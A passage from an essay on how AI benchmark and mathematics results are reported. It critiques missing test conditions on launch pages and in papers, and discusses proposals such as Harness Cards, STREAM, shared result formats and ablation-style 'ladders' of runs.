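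Feng and colleagues also apply the scheme to their work on the Erdős problems. The Gemini-based system Aletheia worked on 700 of them, and they credit it with autonomous solutions to four, or 0.6%. They place three at Level 0 and one at Level 1. They left out problem 397 because it has a near-duplicate on the Chinese selection test.

Even so, these grades leave out much of what determines how hard the model's task was. "Essentially autonomous" covers the mathematical content but not the writing, and human authors wrote the final versions of all the papers. The grade also omits the number of attempts, the computing budget and how people chose the problem. The eigenweights project, for instance, began after the team had watched models make steady progress on a special case as they got more computation, so the team already had reason to expect success. The team's published prompts and model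 outputs can supply some of the missing information, as can the "human–AI interaction cards" it proposes for documenting how people and the model worked together.

Mathematicians also keep a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems*, they distinguish progress an AI made by itself from help it gave by finding earlier research. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement was mistaken because it blurred that distinction. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes problem 728 as the first that mathematicians recognised as solved autonomously by an AI, with no earlier solution found. The AI first produced a formal Lean proof, and a person then wrote a readable version with a lot of help from ChatGPT. A record of contributions doesn't give a success rate unless it includes every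 problem the AI tried.

Feng and colleagues' scheme can be tried on one of OpenAI's October papers, about a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The problem is whether an algorithm exists that can tell if any given equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the question about fractions remained open.

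This result presumably came from one prompt to one agent, which is OpenAI's standard procedure, because it isn't one of the only two exceptions Constantin names. That makes it essentially autonomous.

Leech and colleagues list the result among the most striking in the release, so its significance would be at least Level 3, a major advance, if the proof is correct. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October.

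The autonomy grade also doesn't record whether the agent had the two supporting papers when it started. If it did, it was building on earlier work by the same model rather than starting from scratch. Rediscovering their contents would have been far more impressive, but the result counts as essentially autonomous either way, because an AI did all of the mathematics.

For the result on the zeta function, the autonomy is less certain than the significance, which is at least Level 3. Lean has checked the proof, but the result is one of the two exceptions to the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. A person edited the paper for readability, which doesn't lower the autonomy grade, since people also wrote up Feng and colleagues' autonomous results. Hints about the method would lower it, so the result can't be graded for autonomy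 until OpenAI documents what people told the model during the work.

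## How results are reported, and how they could be

Readers need to know the tools, harness, number of attempts and budget behind a benchmark score to interpret it. Companies publish some of these details, but often in places where few people look. A published proof can be checked by anyone who can follow it, even if they don't know how the model found it.

### One launch page

OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists results on about 40 tests. The table shows where on the page OpenAI states the conditions for seven of them.

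| Benchmark | Astra's score | Tools | Harness | Attempts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | nowhere | footnote | nowhere | nowhere |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | nowhere | nowhere | nowhere | nowhere |
| BrowseComp | 91.5% | nowhere | nowhere | nowhere | nowhere |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | nowhere | nowhere | main text | nowhere |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | row label | nowhere | nowhere | nowhere |
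| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | nowhere | footnote | nowhere | nowhere |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | nowhere | nowhere | nowhere | footnote |

The page doesn't list a token limit, blocked sites or the number of runs for any of the seven results. The Humanity's Last Exam result is labeled "w/ tools" without naming the tools, so readers can't tell whether the model could search the web. The model must have searched the web for BrowseComp, but the page doesn't mention what OpenAI did about online copies of the answer key.

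A note under the tables describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI ran each test at several effort settings and published the best result. Suppose six settings are equally good and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The best of the six scores will then be about 1.9 points too high on average. Readers also can't tell what each score cost to produce, since the best setting may differ from one row to the next.

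Some footnotes change how the results should be interpreted. On a test of exploiting software flaws found between June and August 2026, the table lists Astra at 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%, about a sevenfold difference. According to the footnote, Sol's score is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's listed score is about 3.4 times that figure, but OpenAI doesn't give a comparable figure for Astra.

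On FrontierCode, OpenAI added instructions about writing clean code that fits the project. A footnote gives them in full, but it is attached only to Astra's scores. Astra's 53.3% is within 0.2 points of two Claude models' scores, so even a small benefit from the instructions could have changed the three models' order.

The page does a much better job of reporting attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. According to the main text, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. This lets readers see that Sol solved fewer tasks within four attempts than Astra did in one.

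Other developers disclose different details. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives scores with and without tools and describes the tools. DeepSeek published both scores for its model on Humanity's Last Exam but didn't say which tools it used. Google DeepMind listed the aids behind its 2025 Olympiad medal, but not how many lines of reasoning the model ran at once. Anyone comparing the four companies' results is therefore missing different information for each.

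### A shared format for results

Companies write launch pages for people, so comparing hundreds of them takes a lot of copying by hand. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched a shared file format called Every Eval Ever. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes its four blocks:

- who produced the result, and how
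- which model they tested, and whether they reached it through a company's servers or ran it themselves
- the settings for generating text
- how to interpret the score

Evaluators can also attach the model's answer to every prompt, which lets someone else regrade them.

The format can automatically import results from three common testing programs. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record.

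In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool on this collection and used it to measure what is missing. The collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, but the team scraped some of them from leaderboards, so this doesn't mean that 30 organisations have adopted the format. The team reasoned that an outsider needs at least the temperature and the maximum number of tokens to repeat an ordinary test. Repeating an agent test also requires the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

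Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. The token maximum was missing from 95.6%, and every agent record lacked the plan and limits. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

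These figures describe only what the records contain, and the developers may have published more. Software that copies a score from a table can easily miss a footnote. The basic check also doesn't cover the number of attempts, so a best-of-64 score could pass it.

Unreported conditions would matter less if outsiders regularly repeated the tests, but only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Among 181 groups of results in which different organisations reported the same metric, 94 differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Some of those differences will be noise, since the threshold isn't adjusted for the number of tasks or runs behind each score.

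### An audit of 4,766 papers

Academic papers have more room for methods than a launch page, but they leave out much of the same information. To audit them for *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a large index of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mention language models, and found 112,303. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosing patients, and reported a numerical result.

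For the 4,766 papers with a readable PDF, DeepSeek's model also recorded from the full text which settings the researchers had stated. Settings counted only if they applied to the model under test, so a paper wasn't penalized for omitting the reasoning mode of a model that had none.

| Setting | Share of applicable papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning on or off | 21.2% |
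| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every applicable model setting | 1.18% |

The last row represents 36 of 3,052 papers. The share has risen from 0.6% among papers from 2023 to 3% among those from early 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model's version but only 6.3% mentioned web access. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in their own collection draw a conclusion about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

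A doctor who typed questions into a chatbot with no tools may have seen no reason to say so. The audit counts that omission as missing information, rightly, because a reader can't tell such a paper from one where the chatbot searched the web. But the 5.6% figure doesn't mean that the other 94% of papers concealed the use of tools, and the audit can't show whether the missing settings would have changed any result.

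The sample also has problems. Only a quarter of the papers had a readable PDF, and half of those were medical, compared with 28% of the papers without one. The search relied on words in titles, and a check on two large topics suggested that it found about 60% of the relevant papers. People checked only a sample of the papers that the software accepted, so the error rate among those it rejected is uncertain. Correcting these problems would probably not raise the 1.18% figure to an acceptable level.

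Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the level of capability that the paper's claim is about, and whether reasoning was on. Most papers could cover all three in about two sentences. The core items don't include tools, even though papers reported that setting least often.

### The Harness Card

An agent needs a longer description than a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues, who ran three models in three harnesses, propose that every agent result come with a Harness Card describing seven layers of the harness. The right-hand column summarises the card for their full harness.

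| Layer | What the card records | Entry for the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | sandbox, network access, step and time limits | 50 steps, 120 seconds each |
| Tools | tools offered, their format, how errors reach the model | only tools relevant to the task |
| Context | size limit, compression, memory | 32,000 tokens, old steps summarised |
| Scheduling | the loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation | three tries after a failed call |
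| Observability | logs and saved states | full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | checks on the model's output | self-checks and full validation |
| Governance | permissions and human approval | a list of permitted tools |

A card can show differences that a harness's name doesn't. In the same experiment, the minimal harness allowed the model about 200,000 tokens of context, six times as much as the full harness, but the model scored 8.5 to 13 points lower with it. Without the context entry, a reader might have guessed that the model did better with the full harness because it allowed more context.

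The card has no field for the number of separate attempts or for how the evaluator chose among them, so someone could fill in every layer correctly and still report a best-of-ten score as if it came from one attempt.

A card also can't measure how much the harness contributed. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, grading and stopping rules. Their data show why all four results are needed. Suppose one company reports GLM-5.1 in the full harness, at 65.5%, and another reports GPT-5.4 in the minimal one, at 55.0%. GLM-5.1 seems to be 10.5 points better. But GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% in the full harness and GLM-5.1 scored 52.5% in the minimal one, so GLM-5.1 leads by only 2 points when both use the full harness and trails by 2.5 when both use the minimal one.

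Each cell needs at least two runs. With only one, nobody can tell whether a model suits a particular harness or had a lucky run. The card is a recent proposal, and the team that proposed it completed the example in the paper.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is narrower, covering only tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. For most items, it sets one level for minimum credit and another for full credit.

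To meet the standard's minimum on elicitation, a developer must describe the prompts and say how it sampled answers (including any best-of-N selection) and whether the model had tools or a harness. Full credit also requires the sampling settings and the limits on tokens or time. Other parts of the standard require the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the average or best score, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions.

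STREAM grades how a test is reported and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test itself. In one of its model answers, a fictional developer generated five responses per question and "selected the highest-scoring response", then allowed up to three more tries on questions with low scores. Picking the highest-scoring response requires a grader, so the result is closer to coverage than to what a user would get from one answer. The disclosure is excellent because it gives readers enough detail to notice this.

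*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison gives a baseline for later reports but can't show whether anyone adopted the standard. Reuel and colleagues write that most reporting standards "remain proposals on paper", which they blame on the work of filling in another form by hand.

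### Government guidance

NIST, the US standards agency and parent body of CAISI, published a draft of its own voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance covers both language models and agents, and follows a test through three stages: setting the aim and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Putting the aim first is sensible because the right test conditions depend on the question.

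Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered NIST researchers' findings on the reliability of agents. The international measurement network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), refers readers to the NIST document for advice on designing harnesses and sandboxes. A Canadian government post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, describes its proposals as consistent with both the NIST document and the NAAIMES guide. Official advice is therefore converging, but a reference in another guide is weaker evidence of adoption than a launch page that follows the advice.

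### How independent evaluators report

Outside evaluators can hold conditions fixed across models, which companies testing their own models rarely do. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in one harness with the same tools and no model-specific prompts or retry rules. They ran each task three times and published the average score, pass@3 and pass^3 side by side, so readers can choose the measure that matches their intended use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3.

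Even when every model runs in the same harness, evaluators still have to choose settings such as the reasoning budget. When the team raised that budget from low to high, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on one group of tasks rose by 23.6 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7. Running every model on a low budget would therefore have lowered Gemini's score far more than GPT-5.4's, even though it would have looked fair. The team gave each model the highest budget its maker offers, which avoids that problem but doesn't account for price.

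Another solution is to report results in separate columns. ARC Prize publishes one score with its standard harness and one with the developer's memory features. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists each benchmark with one column for tool use and another for the number of repeats. It runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times with tools and GDP.pdf five times without them.

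Some evaluators, such as ARC Prize, also report the cost next to the score. Zhang and colleagues' cost figures show why this is worth doing even when only the harness changes. With GPT-5.4, the full harness solved more tasks than the minimal one and reduced the cost from $34.19 to $23.05. With GLM-5.1, the full harness also improved results but raised the cost from $12.54 to $21.39.

### A reporting line

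Most of what these proposals have in common fits into one line:

> [Model, version and effort] scored [result and margin of error] on [benchmark, version and number of tasks], measured as [pass@1, pass@k or pass^k, over how many runs]. It ran in [harness and version] with [tools and blocked sites], [limit per attempt] and [human help]. Answers were chosen by [method], and the cost per task was [amount].

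The entries for model, tools, sampling, limits and runs come from STREAM, and those for harness and network access come from the Harness Card. The cost entry follows ARC Prize's practice. The line also needs to state how answers were chosen, which neither the Harness Card nor the basic check in *Evaluation Cards* covers. An entry can be "none" or "not recorded" but not blank, because a blank could mean either.

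OpenAI's launch page contains the sentence "Astra also saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize published most of the missing conditions, so the claim could read:

GPT-6 Astra at high effort scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, in a single run that cost about $19,000. The run used OpenAI's features for keeping hidden reasoning and compacting context, with no code interpreter or web access. The score was the best of six effort settings. The best score in ARC Prize's standard harness was 62.7%.

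The rewritten claim is still impressive, but it no longer implies that the benchmark has nothing left to measure, since there are still 37 points to gain with the standard harness. Readers who see GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% elsewhere can also compare it with the right number.

### A ladder of runs

The reporting line describes one setup. An evaluator can measure how much each aid adds by running the same model on the same tasks several times, with one more aid at each step. The numbers in this table are invented, for a test of 100 tasks.

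| Setup | Tasks solved | Gain | Cost per task | Cost per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold run | 30 | | $0.05 | |
| Add a code interpreter | 42 | 12 | $0.20 | $1.25 |
| Add web search | 50 | 8 | $0.50 | $3.75 |
| Add four more attempts and a majority vote | 56 | 6 | $2.50 | $33 |
| Full workflow: add notes, self-checks and retries | 64 | 8 | $12.00 | $119 |

The company could truthfully announce 64%. The ladder shows that the model solves 30 of those tasks without help, that code accounts for the largest gain, and that the last eight tasks cost about $119 each. It doesn't show how much notes, self-checks and retries each contributed to those eight, because the evaluator added all three together. The fourth row scores only the answer that won the vote on each task. If the evaluator counted a task as solved whenever any of the five attempts was right, the figure might be 65,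 and it would belong in a separate column for coverage.

The gains also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the evaluator also runs the model with web search but no code, and it solves 45 tasks:

| Tasks solved (invented) | Without web | With web |
|---|---|---|
| Without code | 30 | 45 |
| With code | 42 | 50 |

If the evaluator adds code first, code gets credit for 12 tasks and the web for 8. If the web comes first, it gets credit for 15 and code for 5. The total is 20 either way. The difference comes from seven tasks that the model can solve with either aid alone, for example by calculating a number or looking it up. Whichever aid the evaluator adds first gets credit for all seven.

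Some tasks have the opposite effect. If the model has to download a data file and then analyse it, neither aid is enough alone, so the whole improvement is attributed to whichever aid is added second.

One fair way to divide the credit is to average each aid's gain over every possible order of adding the aids, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Here code gets (12 + 5)/2 = 8.5 tasks and the web gets (8 + 15)/2 = 11.5. This reverses the ranking from the ladder, in which code mattered more. But the average requires running every combination of aids, and four aids have 16 combinations. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to publish the order of the ladder and run all four combinations only for the two aids that people are most likely to argue about.

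The example also assumes that an aid never makes the model fail a task it would otherwise solve, but real tools sometimes do. If the model solves 14 tasks only with web search and 6 only without it, the net gain of 8 has a standard error of about 4.4 tasks, so a single run of each setup isn't quite enough to establish that web search helped.

### Objections

The obvious objection is cost, which is much higher for long tasks. Zhang and colleagues' grid of three models and three harnesses cost $216, which almost any laboratory can afford. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, so one run of the benchmark's 77 tasks costs about $31,000. Astra's half of a two-by-two design, with two runs per cell, would require four runs and cost about $122,000.

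Stating the conditions takes almost no extra work, however, because the company had to choose them before it could run the test. The lower steps of a ladder are also cheap compared with the top one. In the invented example, the first four setups together cost $3.25 per task and the full workflow costs $12, so a company that has already paid for the workflow can add the rest of the ladder for 27% more.

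Companies may also want to protect trade secrets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies compete partly through their harnesses, and a complete Harness Card could help a rival copy one. Most of the reporting line would reveal little, though. A company can disclose that it ran eight agents and took a majority vote without publishing its prompts. When details would help someone misuse a model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement could protect commercial secrets. Outsiders, who now have to trust the company, would have to trust the independent body instead.

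Disclosure alone doesn't stop a company from trying twenty harnesses and describing only the one that made its model look best. Zhang and colleagues list this as an open problem. To show how much the harness can matter, they cite Grok 4, which scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a public harness and 72% to 75% in xAI's own. Both results may be sound, and a customer who will use xAI's harness should want the result from that harness. But readers need the public-harness result to compare Grok 4 with a rival, so a company that reports results from its own harness should also report results from a common one.

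Registering the plan in advance would also make it harder to hide the other nineteen harnesses. Reuel and colleagues' format has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field is empty in every record in their collection. A common harness can also favour a model if its design happens to match the way one company trains, but it is harder for a company to choose a common harness after seeing the scores.

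Many readers want a single number, and Artificial Analysis publishes an index that combines nine tests. By the published weights, 70% of the index comes from tests with tools and 30% from tests without, so a two-point lead could come from better use of tools, better recall of facts, or both. The index is fine for a rough ranking, but not as evidence about the model alone.

Policy staff told Reuel and colleagues that they had little time to piece technical details together, so the team's tool has a summary view that reports missing settings in plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A headline can also state the settings plainly. For example, "56% with code, web search and a vote of five attempts; 30% without" gives both results and is short enough for a chart.
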